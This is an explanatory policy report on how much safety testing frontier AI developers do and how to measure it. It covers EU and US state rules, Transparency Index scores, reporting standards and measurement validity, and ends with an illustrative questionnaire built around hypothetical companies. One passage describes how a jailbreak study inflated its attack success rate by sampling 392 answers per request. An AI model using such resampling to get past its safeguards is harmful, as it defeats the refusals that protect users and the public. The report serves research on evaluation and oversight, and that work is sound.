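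The code mentions red-teaming only in a list of possible methods, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people, so a company could comply without doing anything it called red-teaming. The code doesn't define red-teaming, and it defines "model evaluation" as "a systemic risk assessment technique that can be used in all stages", which excludes almost nothing.

It is more precise about outsiders, who must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. This test is more workable than the Future of Life Institute survey's ban on any financial tie, since a laboratory with many clients can accept a fee without depending on it.

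Outside evaluation is compulsory, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company may go without it if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the company can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. A developer that releases five sizes of a model might therefore comply by having outsiders test only the largest and relying on the first exception for the other four.

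The code helps measurement most through the report each company sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks, how the company ran and scored the tests, and what access it gave outside evaluators. It also compares the risks with safeguards in place to those of the model at its full capability, a comparison that Bowen and colleagues found most developers weren't publishing. For each relevant evaluation, the company supplies at least five random samples of test inputs and model outputs.

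Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like but not to verify a success rate. If 7.5% of attacks on Fenwick's model succeeded, five random samples would have a 68% chance of including no successful attacks. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

Very little of this becomes public. Companies publish a summary only where it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it describes the results and safeguards only at a high level. They can remove commercially sensitive information from it. Commission officials may therefore be able to count the tests run on a model when outside researchers can't.

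| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Published July 2025; enforcement of the underlying law from August 2026 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
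| Testing | The company describes its own approach and must follow it | Same, "in detail" | Same as California | State-of-the-art evaluations of at least four dangers |
| Red-teaming defined | No | No | No | No, given as an example |
| Evaluation defined | No | No | No | Yes, very broadly |
| Outside evaluators | The company describes their use and reports their involvement | Same | Same | Required, with two exceptions |
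| Independent audit of compliance | No | No | Every year | Not required in all cases |
| Public record | Framework, summary of assessments and results | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries where necessary |

### Why compliance isn't a testing rate

The state laws will make it easy to calculate what share of developers have published a framework, but this compliance rate can be high even if the companies do little testing.

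METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows how much companies' safety frameworks differ. Twenty companies had promised to publish one under commitments that began at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and twelve had done so by December 2025. All twelve included some form of accountability, such as internal or external oversight. Nine covered when or how often the company would evaluate its models, and seven covered how it would bring out a model's full capabilities during tests.

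| Measure | Companies | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 | 60% |
| Framework covers the timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | 45% |
| Framework covers bringing out full capabilities | 7 | 35% |

METR compared what the companies had written, so none of these shares measures how many tests they ran. xAI's framework is one of those with no schedule for evaluations, but the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had reported tests in four areas of danger. The coding company Magic promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying a frontier coding model, but it could keep that promise without running any tests as long as it didn't deploy such a model.

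A legal duty to publish a framework makes publication a weaker measure of testing. If every large developer now publishes one because California requires it, the share with a framework will rise to 100%, even if none of them runs an extra test.

Checking whether companies follow their frameworks is more informative but creates another problem. The Illinois audits will compare companies with "their own standards", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. Suppose that Fenwick, Harrow and Colby have all grown large enough for the law to apply:

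| | What the framework promises | What the company did | Followed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenwick | Tests for five dangers | Tested for four | No |
| Harrow | One benchmark | Ran the benchmark | Yes |
| Colby | A review of research on similar models | Did the review | Yes |

All three developers published a framework, and two followed theirs. The third, Fenwick, ran four of the group's five tests. The law sets no minimum number of tests, so an auditor could not cite one to argue that Colby's framework is too weak to satisfy the law. Fenwick could get a clean report next year by promising less in its framework, but it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days, which might deter it.

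The summaries that companies publish with each model are a better source for counting tests. They concern a particular model, include results and mention outside evaluators. A company can also face a penalty for making a materially false statement about its catastrophic risks. Omissions are more informative too, because if a large developer's report includes no assessment of biological weapons, the developer either made none under its framework or broke the law. But the summaries don't have to include tests that a company ran outside its framework, so they will still undercount safety testing in the broad sense.

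### The federal plan to collect red-team results

The US government once planned to collect red-team results directly from developers. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to it every quarter, including the results of red-team tests. The proposal followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order and used the order's broad definition of red-teaming.

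President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The state laws use the order's computing threshold, as DLA Piper notes of California's, but not its definition of red-teaming. The plan would have required a fixed list of companies to answer officials' questions using a shared definition. But companies would have reported their own results, so officials would still have needed audits to find an omission like Fenwick's 300 attempts.

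## Comparing figures across years and sources

Under the Commerce Department's plan, officials would have asked large developers the same questions every quarter, so they could have tracked changes in testing. Published figures are harder to compare across years because the people who produce them often change the questions, the companies covered or the evidence used.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models, which are large models that can serve as the basis for many products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have run it since October 2023. It has 100 indicators, and a developer earns one point on each by disclosing a particular piece of information. A few indicators concern testing, but most concern subjects such as training data, electricity use and rules for users. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Stanford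 HAI, in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), presented the latest result as evidence that the industry is withholding key information.

### What changed besides the companies' behaviour

| Edition | Average | Developers | Indicators | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | The original 100 | Researchers searched for public information |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | The same 100 | Companies wrote reports for the index |
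| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | 9 kept, 36 altered, 55 new | Seven companies wrote reports; researchers compiled the other six |

Much of the 21-point rise in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) came from the change in evidence. The indicators were the same as in the first edition, so new definitions can't explain it. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), companies used their 2024 reports to publish previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If all those disclosures earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41. The rise can fairly be called an improvement in transparency because the information did become public, but a company could have earned a point by describing a test it had run long before.

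In 2025 the researchers rewrote most of the indicators, making some stricter and others easier to meet. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. On energy use, a company that rents its computers can now earn the point by explaining why it lacks the figures. Without scoring the same companies under both sets of rules, nobody can tell whether these changes raised or lowered the average, or by how much.

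The evidence also changed again in 2025, when seven companies wrote their own reports and researchers compiled reports for six others. The first group averaged 54 and the second 25. Companies that write their own reports can disclose information that researchers couldn't find, but companies that don't take part may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others 3.5. The second group therefore seems less open, but its average was only about a quarter lower on these indicators, compared with more than half lower on the full index. Much of the difference in total scores probably comes from who wrote the report.

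Even a careful search misses a lot. For the six companies that submitted no report, the researchers also had an AI agent look for evidence. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. After the companies had a chance to respond to their draft scores, the average score for all 13 companies rose by nearly ten points.

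### Taking the fall apart

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index. Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, reports in its summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), that AI21 Labs' score fell by less than ten points, so the table gives a range for that company.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 67 to 75 | 66 | −1 to −9 |
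| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Average | 54 to 55 | 49 | −5 to −6 |

The average for the nine developers that stayed in the index fell by five or six points, about a third of the overall fall of 17. The rest came from changes in which companies were covered. Five developers left the index after 2024, including that year's top scorer, which had 85 points. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined, and their average was 21.5.

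| Step | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 58 | |
| Remove the five that left | 54 to 55 | About −3 |
| Give the remaining nine their 2025 scores | 49 | −5 to −6 |
| Add the four newcomers | 41 | −8.5 |

The newcomers affect the average so much partly because the researchers changed their rule for including companies. In 2024 they scored only developers that submitted a report, but in 2025 they also scored six that didn't, because leaving out companies as important as Anthropic and DeepSeek would have made the index less useful. Under the 2024 rule, the 2025 average would have been 54, only four points lower than the year before.

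Seven companies wrote their own reports in both years, and their average fell by one or two points. Anthropic and Mistral, which did not, lost 5 and 37 points. Leaving out those two makes the evidence more consistent, but it could hide a real decline, because a company that stops answering questions may have become more secretive. Stanford CRFM reports that 30% of the companies it approached in 2025 agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

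With only nine companies, a single one can skew the average. Excluding IBM, scores fell by about ten points on average. A safer summary is that seven of the nine scored lower and the median change was a fall of five or six points.

Even the nine-company comparison doesn't measure the same things in both years. Only nine indicators, worth at most one point each, stayed the same, so at least 20 of the 29 points that Meta lost came from indicators that the researchers had altered, added or dropped. The index also scores one flagship model per company, and the flagships changed. Mistral's was open-weight in 2024 and closed in 2025, so some of the fall in its score reflects a different kind of product.

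Some companies did become less open, though. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing supplier in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. In its technical report on Llama 2, Meta set out the kinds of harmful behaviour it had considered, but it published no technical report for Llama 4. These examples are better evidence of a decline than the 17-point drop.

### The testing indicators on their own

Five of the 100 indicators cover risks and how companies test for them.

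| What the company had to disclose | Companies, of 13 | Which |
|---|---|---|
| The risks it considered | 9 (69%) | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, Writer |
| The parties it contracted to evaluate risks | 5 (38%) | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| Results of its own risk evaluations, published at release | 4 (31%) | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
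| Outside testing before release, with its terms and any payments | 2 (15%) | IBM, Writer |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk evaluations | 1 (8%) | IBM |

Based on their subtotals, the companies earned 21 points on the five indicators. The other four indicators account for 19 of those points, which leaves 2 for outside testing before release.

That figure of two companies leaves out some that had outsiders test their models but didn't disclose enough about the work. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI names METR, Apollo Research, and the American and British government institutes among those with early access to its o3 model. OpenAI got no point for outside testing before release because it hadn't disclosed the terms of the work or any payments. Its account of early access earned the point for contracted evaluators but not the point for special access, which required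 statistics on everyone who had such access. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records a zero for outside testing for the same reason, although Anthropic had named several testers.

A company can also earn the point by stating that no outsider tested its model before release. IBM and Writer could therefore have earned theirs either by fully disclosing the terms of outside testing or by stating that there was none.

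Suppose Fenwick names its outside testers but doesn't disclose their terms, and so gets the same scores as OpenAI. The next year it stops using outside testers and says so. It keeps the point for contracted evaluators, because a statement that it has none also qualifies, and gains the point for outside testing. Its transparency score therefore rises by one even though it no longer uses outside testers.

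This is reasonable in an index of transparency, since a plain "none" gives the public more information than a vague yes, but it makes the indicator a poor measure of testing. A researcher who wanted to count outside tests could code the published company reports again, marking yes for any company that named an outside tester of the unreleased model.

### What the total hides

Because the five risk indicators make up only 5% of the total score, a company can score well without disclosing much about testing. Writer came second overall with 72 points but earned two of the five risk points. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned three, with totals of 66, 46 and 35.

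The results are similar if testing is defined more widely to include five more indicators, which cover the safeguards a company adds in the later stages of training and whether it measured their effect. On these ten indicators, IBM earned nine points, Anthropic and OpenAI seven each, and Writer four. Most of Writer's overall lead over OpenAI came from indicators on other subjects, such as training data, computing and how people use the model. The data acquisition group alone has 12 indicators, more than twice as many as the risk group.

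For the 2025 edition, the researchers merged the earlier indicators on risks, limitations and trustworthiness and added two on outside evaluation. The fall in the overall average is therefore not evidence that companies disclosed less about their safety tests. Extending the 2025 testing figures back to 2023 would require scoring the old models again.

### Four companies in several sources

The Transparency Index overlaps with the Future of Life Institute's safety index. The next table compares their evidence on four companies. It leaves out the Institute's grades because they combine too many other subjects.

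| Source and question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index 2025: total | 46 | 35 | 41 | 31 |
| Transparency Index 2025: flagship model | Claude 4 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 |
| Transparency Index 2025: risk results published at release | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Transparency Index 2025: contracted evaluators disclosed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Institute, summer 2025: substantive tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
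| Institute, 2026: areas of danger tested, of five | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Institute's 2026 survey: outside tests before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In 2025 the two sources rated Google differently. The Future of Life Institute counted it among the three of seven companies that reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities, while the Transparency Index gave it no point for risk evaluation. Timing probably explains much of the difference. The Index requires results at release, and Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released the model without a model card. A company that publishes good results weeks late would miss the Index's point but could still be counted by the Institute. The Index also requires figures for most of the risks a company lists, so a brief model card might not have earned the point even if it had been on time.

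The meaning of "release" was in dispute. In Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the lawmakers ask Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model. If release instead meant the end of a public trial period, a card published during the trial would be on time.

Google's "no" on outside testing in the Transparency Index and its "yes" in the Institute's survey are based on different evidence about different models. Fortune noted in April 2025 that Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK government's institute for testing, but the Transparency Index gave Google no credit for disclosing contracted evaluators for Gemini 2.5. The following year, Google named three outside testers when the survey asked directly about a newer model. These sources don't show that Google began using outside testers between the two dates.

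Meta's move from "no" in 2025 to "yes" in 2026 is more likely to reflect a real change. The first answer concerned Llama 4, whose model card drew criticism for being short, and the second concerned Muse Spark, for which Meta published much more. The Institute also left Meta off its 2025 list but found tests in four areas of danger in 2026, although the two editions measured different things.

The sources agree that outsiders tested Anthropic's models but differ in how many testers they name. The Transparency Index's report on Claude 4 lists Apollo Research, Deloitte, and the American and British government institutes. In the Institute's 2026 survey, Anthropic named only the British institute. The shorter list doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic cut back sharply on outside testing, because the first list draws on long public documents and the second is a short survey answer about a later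 model.

OpenAI's results depend heavily on what a source counts. It came seventh of 13 in the Transparency Index but first of 16 in the scoring of companies' promises to the White House. That scoring covered subjects such as training data much less than the Transparency Index did. The AI Agent Index lists documented outside tests for two OpenAI products. All three sources could miss GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025 without a safety report because it didn't consider it a frontier model, according to Fortune.

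### Keeping a series comparable

An index with fixed questions would become less useful as the technology changed. For example, the original indicators did not cover synthetic training data or the standards that let AI agents exchange information. The researchers had good reasons to revise them, but they could have made the results easier to compare.

One way to compare editions is to rescore old cases under the new definitions. For the nine companies in both editions, applying the 36 altered indicators to the 2024 models would take 324 judgements, a quarter of the 1,300 needed for the whole 2025 edition. The 55 new indicators would be harder, because nobody asked companies about those subjects in 2024. If an old report doesn't mention a subject it was never meant to cover, the answer is unknown, and scoring it as zero would exaggerate any later improvement. Rescoring also requires archived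 copies of the old documents.

Another way is to run both versions of an index for one year. Suppose an index of Fenwick, Harrow and Colby changes its rules in its second year:

| | Year 1, old rules | Year 2, old rules | Year 2, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenwick | 60 | 58 | 44 |
| Harrow | 50 | 52 | 47 |
| Colby | 40 | 34 | 29 |
| Average | 50 | 48 | 40 |

Scores fall ten points between the first and last columns. The middle column shows that the companies' disclosures account for two of those points and the new rules for eight. Adding eight points to every later score would not convert it back to the old scale, because the new rules lowered Fenwick's score by 14 points and the others' by five each. Scoring year 2 under both sets of rules separates the two effects for that year only, and later years should be compared only with year 2 under the new rules.

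Scoring companies under both the old and new rules takes more work and means asking them more questions, which could discourage them from taking part. An index's publisher could limit the extra work by applying the old rules only to companies that were in the previous edition, and only for indicators that have since been changed or dropped.

Publishing the score for every indicator lets other people make comparisons the researchers didn't plan. The Transparency Index has done this from the start, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Readers can use these scores to look at testing separately from electricity use, or to compare companies on just the nine unchanged indicators. Nine indicators are too few to represent transparency as a whole, but changes in their scores can't come from new wording.

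If a definition changes and no year was measured under both versions, the series has a break, and a chart should show a gap there instead of a line joining the points. On a chart of the Transparency Index, the line could join 2023 and 2024, with a note about the change in evidence, and break before 2025. The average for companies in both editions should appear beside the overall average, because a change in the companies covered can move the result as much as a change in the rules.

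The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. A journal also published that edition's paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who builds a series from publication dates could mistake the journal version for a 2026 edition and conclude that transparency had stopped falling.

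## Reporting a figure that others can compare

Researchers can rescore an old model, or look at testing separately from the rest of an index, only if the developer wrote down what it tested and how. Several groups have proposed standard forms for recording this. The forms would make it easier to count how much testing takes place, though they were not designed for that. Researchers have also scored real reports against some of the forms and identified which details developers leave out.

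### Forms for describing a test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the most detailed reporting standards. It covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities that could help someone build a weapon. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat behind the test, how the questions were written and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's scores, a comparison such as human experts' scores, and how the company interprets the results.

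Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth a whole point. For example, to meet the minimum on the size of a test, a system card must give the number of questions. To get full credit, a company that used only part of a longer test must also explain how it chose that part. The information must be in the card itself, but a company can withhold dangerous details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body that vouches for them in the card.

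STREAM grades how fully a model card reports a test, so a badly designed test could score well if the card described it in enough detail for readers to see its flaws.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard, and they chose cards that were among the most detailed of spring 2025. STREAM has 28 criteria, or 23 when alternatives are counted together. Each of 16 criteria was met in part or in full by at least one card, but no card met any of the other seven. No card gave an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or the evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion.

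Pooling the best parts of three cards makes each card look better than it is. For any single test, Gemini's card met at most five of 19 applicable criteria, and Claude's met at most 11 of 23. The cards came out before STREAM did, so the scores show what companies reported unprompted, not whether they have adopted the standard.

The format of a test can change what its result means. OpenAI's card reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the earlier o1 on a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A count of tests would be the same for both formats, but someone who read only the card could have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1.

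*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting format that deals more with the circumstances of a test. It has six main headings: who the testers were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Testers also have to justify their choices, state their assumptions and state their limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside testers from 0 to 2 on each of these nine points, and the average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and what the testers examined (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and the testers' selection and pay (0.15).

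Only three of the 20 reports gave any information about selection, pay or conflicts of interest, and those three mostly described people hired to provide human comparison scores, not the testers. A researcher using these reports to count independent tests would have to mark nearly all the tests as unknown. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, only two called for reports to disclose the testers' access and resources.

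Because developers rarely fill in new forms, *Evaluation Cards* uses software to gather published benchmark results and show readers which details are missing, without grading anyone. Of about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the testers allowed in the model's answers. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outsiders gave about 17%.

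The software also sorts each score by level, from a family of benchmarks down to a single part of one. This would help with counting tests, because a suite of six benchmarks counts as either one test or six, depending on the level.

For red-teaming, Feffer and colleagues wrote a set of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, the organisers record the model version, the safeguards already in place, the weakness they are looking for, the members of the team and what would count as success. During the exercise, they record the testers' instructions, methods, access and resources. Afterwards, they record the time, money and computing used, who may read the findings, and who is responsible for fixing the problems. The questions have no required answers or scores, so two companies could answer at length without giving researchers figures they can compare.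 In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, organisers usually disclosed what they spent on crowd workers but not on experts.

| Form | Tests covered | Most useful detail for a count |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Exact model version, and the safeguards active during the test |
| Audit cards | Any evaluation | How the developer chose and paid the testers |
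| Evaluation cards | Benchmarks | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score |
| Question bank | Red-teaming | Time, money and expertise used |

Government bodies have been working mainly on benchmarks. In early 2026 NIST requested comments on draft voluntary practices (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes three stages in the draft, the last of which is analysing and reporting the results. A July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes tests of AI agents and red-teaming, including automated red-teaming. The planned ISO and IEC specification on red-teaming is meant to cover reporting but isn't finished. Reporting rules are therefore least developed for red-teaming, the kind of testing that surveys and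 policies name most often.

None of the newer reporting forms is close to standard practice. *Evaluation Cards* compared 15 earlier forms and tools, including STREAM and audit cards, and found that most reporting forms were still only proposals. System cards are the main exception, but each company largely decides what to include in its own.

### Defining the concept before scoring it

Even if every developer filled in the same form, the resulting figures could mean little unless researchers had first agreed on what they measured. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) borrows a method from political science for doing this. A researcher starts with a loose idea, turns it into a precise definition, writes a procedure for labelling cases, and only then labels them. AI researchers often skip the second step,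 for instance by paying people to label a chatbot's answers as stereotyping without first defining stereotyping.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe any measurement as the amount of a concept in instances from a population, and argue that all four parts need defining. Two figures from earlier in this subject show why:

| | SemiAnalysis | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Share (3.6%) | Share (80%) |
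| Concept | A published safety result for the named model | Outside tests before release, as the company reports them |
| Instances | Releases | Companies, each answering for one model |
| Population | All releases by nine Chinese developers, 2021 to September 2026 | Five companies that replied, of nine chosen |

The headline "3.6% of Chinese models undergo safety testing" would turn a figure about published results into one about testing, and "80% of AI companies use outside testers" would change the population the figure covers. Stating all four parts of a figure, along with the number of unknown cases, makes it harder to misquote.

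The population matters for test results too. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that results from red-teamers' attacks will greatly overstate how often a problem occurs in ordinary use. If 7.5% of specialists' attacks on a model succeed, that doesn't mean 7.5% of customers' conversations go wrong.

The steps also help to sort out disagreements. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish debates about concepts from debates about procedures. Whether a network penetration test counts as red-teaming is a question about the concept, and regulators or customers can have useful opinions on it. Whether a coder overlooked a penetration test on page 140 of a system card is a question about procedure. NIST (2026) sought both kinds of knowledge in August, when it invited comments on its draft evaluation framework from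 people who run evaluations and from people who read the reports, including procurement specialists.

A later paper shows how comparisons go wrong without these steps. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined attack success rates, the figures red-teamers most often use to compare models or methods. They consider a comparison fair only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are valid.

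One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined broke the first condition. It reported that a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. But the new method generated 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising, while the older method generated one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. When they sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each without a jailbreak, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

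Counting the companies that use outside testers can overstate how much outside testing happens. Suppose a developer puts out 20 releases a year, and each one independently has a 10% chance of going to outside testers. There is an 88% chance that at least one will, so a survey of companies would probably count this developer as using outside testers, even though they test only one in ten of its releases on average.

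The second condition can fail even when two groups use the same procedure. Suppose half of all attacks succeed on each of two models, and an automatic judge labels 80% of attacks correctly on both. On one model, it labels 90% of the successes correctly but also labels 30% of the failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of 60%. On the other, it labels 76% of the successes correctly and 16% of the failures as successes, so it reports 46%. The models are equally vulnerable, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

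People who code system cards could also make different mistakes on different cards. They might miss tests in a 200-page card and read too much into a vague sentence in a two-page one. An overall rate of agreement between coders would hide this. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model, and researchers counting safety tests could likewise report coders' agreement separately for each company.

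Red-teamers often set out to show that a failure is possible, and one well-documented example is enough to show this. A reporting form should therefore allow a finding to be reported without a failure rate.

### What statistics on research and development settled

Statisticians once had a similar problem with research and development (R&D). It also covers many activities, and companies also describe it as they please. In June 1963 the OECD met national experts in Frascati, Italy, to agree on how to survey R&D. The resulting guide, the *Frascati Manual*, had reached its seventh edition by 2015. The OECD uses the manual as the basis for its statistics on R&D spending and staff in member countries and other major economies, according to the OECD's *Glossary, Annexes and Complementary Material*.

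Under the seventh edition of the OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015), an activity is R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Building a prototype counts if the main aim is to improve it further. Routine tests don't count, even if research staff run them. A blood test at a check-up is therefore not R&D, but a special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug is.

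Some rulings on what counts as R&D are conventions. For international comparisons, countries can count the first three of the four phases of clinical trials as R&D. The fourth, which follows a drug's approval, counts only if it brings a further scientific or technological advance. Someone could argue for a different cut-off, but countries that use the same one can compare their figures.

Much of this would work for safety testing. A published list of borderline cases would settle whether a bug bounty counts, or whether a product gets credit for tests of the model inside it. Under the manual, a company can also count R&D that it keeps secret, as long as it records what it did and what resulted. That rule would include the work of Fenwick's biologist, who recorded the weapons scores but published nothing, and exclude the afternoon the engineers spent on malicious code, because they wrote nothing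 down.

The criterion of novelty used in R&D statistics doesn't suit safety testing. Running the same 2,000 harmful requests on every release is routine, and it is useful partly because repeating the test can reveal that a new version has become worse. Money and staff, the usual units of R&D statistics, are also poor measures of how much testing a company does.

The manual also has the backing of a standing working party of national experts who supply the statistics. Safety testing has no equivalent body. The manual has five criteria and half a century of practice behind it, but it still says that distinguishing experimental development from the work that follows sometimes takes "engineering judgement".

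### An illustrative questionnaire

The questionnaire below is an illustration, and nobody has tried it on real companies. A developer would fill in one form for each test of each named release. For a release it hadn't tested, it would enter 0 for the first item and stop, so untested releases stay in the total. Every item has codes for "not known" and "declined to answer", so a blank doesn't have to be counted as "no".

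| Item | Question | Answer codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Activity | What kind of test was it? | 0 no test; 1 fixed list of prompts or tasks; 2 open-ended probing by people; 3 automated attack; 4 trial of how much the model helps people; 5 attack on the network |
| 2. Adversary | Did the testers change their approach to get past refusals or other defences? | 0 no; 1 yes |
| 3. Tester and ties | Who ran the test? | 1 own staff; 2 outsiders in whom the developer has a stake; 3 paid outsiders, no stake; 4 unpaid outsiders, no stake |
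| 4. Version | Which version did they test? | 1 an earlier one; 2 the released one; 3 both |
| 5. Safeguards | Were the safeguards on? | 1 on; 2 off; 3 tested both ways |
| 6. Timing | When did the test end? | 1 before wide use by staff; 2 after that but before public release; 3 after release |
| 7. Risks | Which risks did it cover? (Mark all that apply) | B biological or chemical weapons; C cyberattacks; L loss of control; M manipulation; O other |
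| 8. Amount | How much work was it? | Hours of testers' work; for automated attacks, the number of distinct scenarios |
| 9. Disclosure | What has the developer published? | 0 nothing; 1 that the test took place; 2 its findings; 3 its findings and method |

The codes need short definitions. For item 5, the definition of "off" could follow Bowen and colleagues, who propose that a model without safeguards should at least comply fully with any request it can carry out. A model that only refuses less often than usual wouldn't qualify.

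Suppose Fenwick and Harrow both answer yes to the question "Do you red-team?" Fenwick means the exercise that the auditor examined, in which paid specialists spent 66 working days trying to get an earlier version of the model to help with weapons and cyberattacks. They finished before the public release but after Fenwick's staff had begun using the model widely, and Fenwick published a success rate. Harrow means a test that it ran a week after release and published nothing about. Two of its engineers sent its model 2,000 plainly worded requests for abusive content and spent half a day reading the answers.

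| Item | Fenwick | Harrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Activity | 2 | 1 |
| 2. Adversary | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Tester and ties | 3 | 1 |
| 4. Version | 1 | 2 |
| 5. Safeguards | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Timing | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Risks | B, C | O |
| 8. Amount | 528 hours | 8 hours |
| 9. Disclosure | 2 | 0 |

Both developers answered yes to the yes-or-no question, which gives a red-teaming rate of 100%. From the coded answers, a researcher could report that one of the two ran an adversarial test, one tested the version it released, and neither did both. Each of these figures has a clear meaning, and another researcher who preferred a different definition could calculate a new rate without contacting the companies again.

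The codes are labels, not scores. Harrow has the higher timing code because it tested the model after the public was already using it, so adding up the codes would reward the delay.

The form also depends on honest answers. Fenwick can truthfully enter 2 for disclosure even though the 2% success rate it published left out 300 attempts, and only an audit would reveal the omission.

### Whether to fix a standard now

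A standard written today could soon describe tests that hardly anyone runs. Within a year of STREAM's publication, OpenAI was using a trained model to attack its other models, a method very different from the benchmarks STREAM covers. NIST wrote in its call for comments that consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". McCaslin and colleagues describe STREAM as version 1 and expect to find errors in it.

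Companies might also do the minimum. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise, and a reporting form carries the same risk. The form could even affect which tests a developer chooses, because a benchmark of 2,000 prompts is much easier to describe than two weeks of improvised testing by experts.

Thorough reporting also takes time from testers who often have little to spare, particularly in small organisations, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on audit cards. The benefit is less certain, since standards bodies often don't check whether their work has any effect. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a NIST report which found that AI standards often lack a formal way to measure their adoption.

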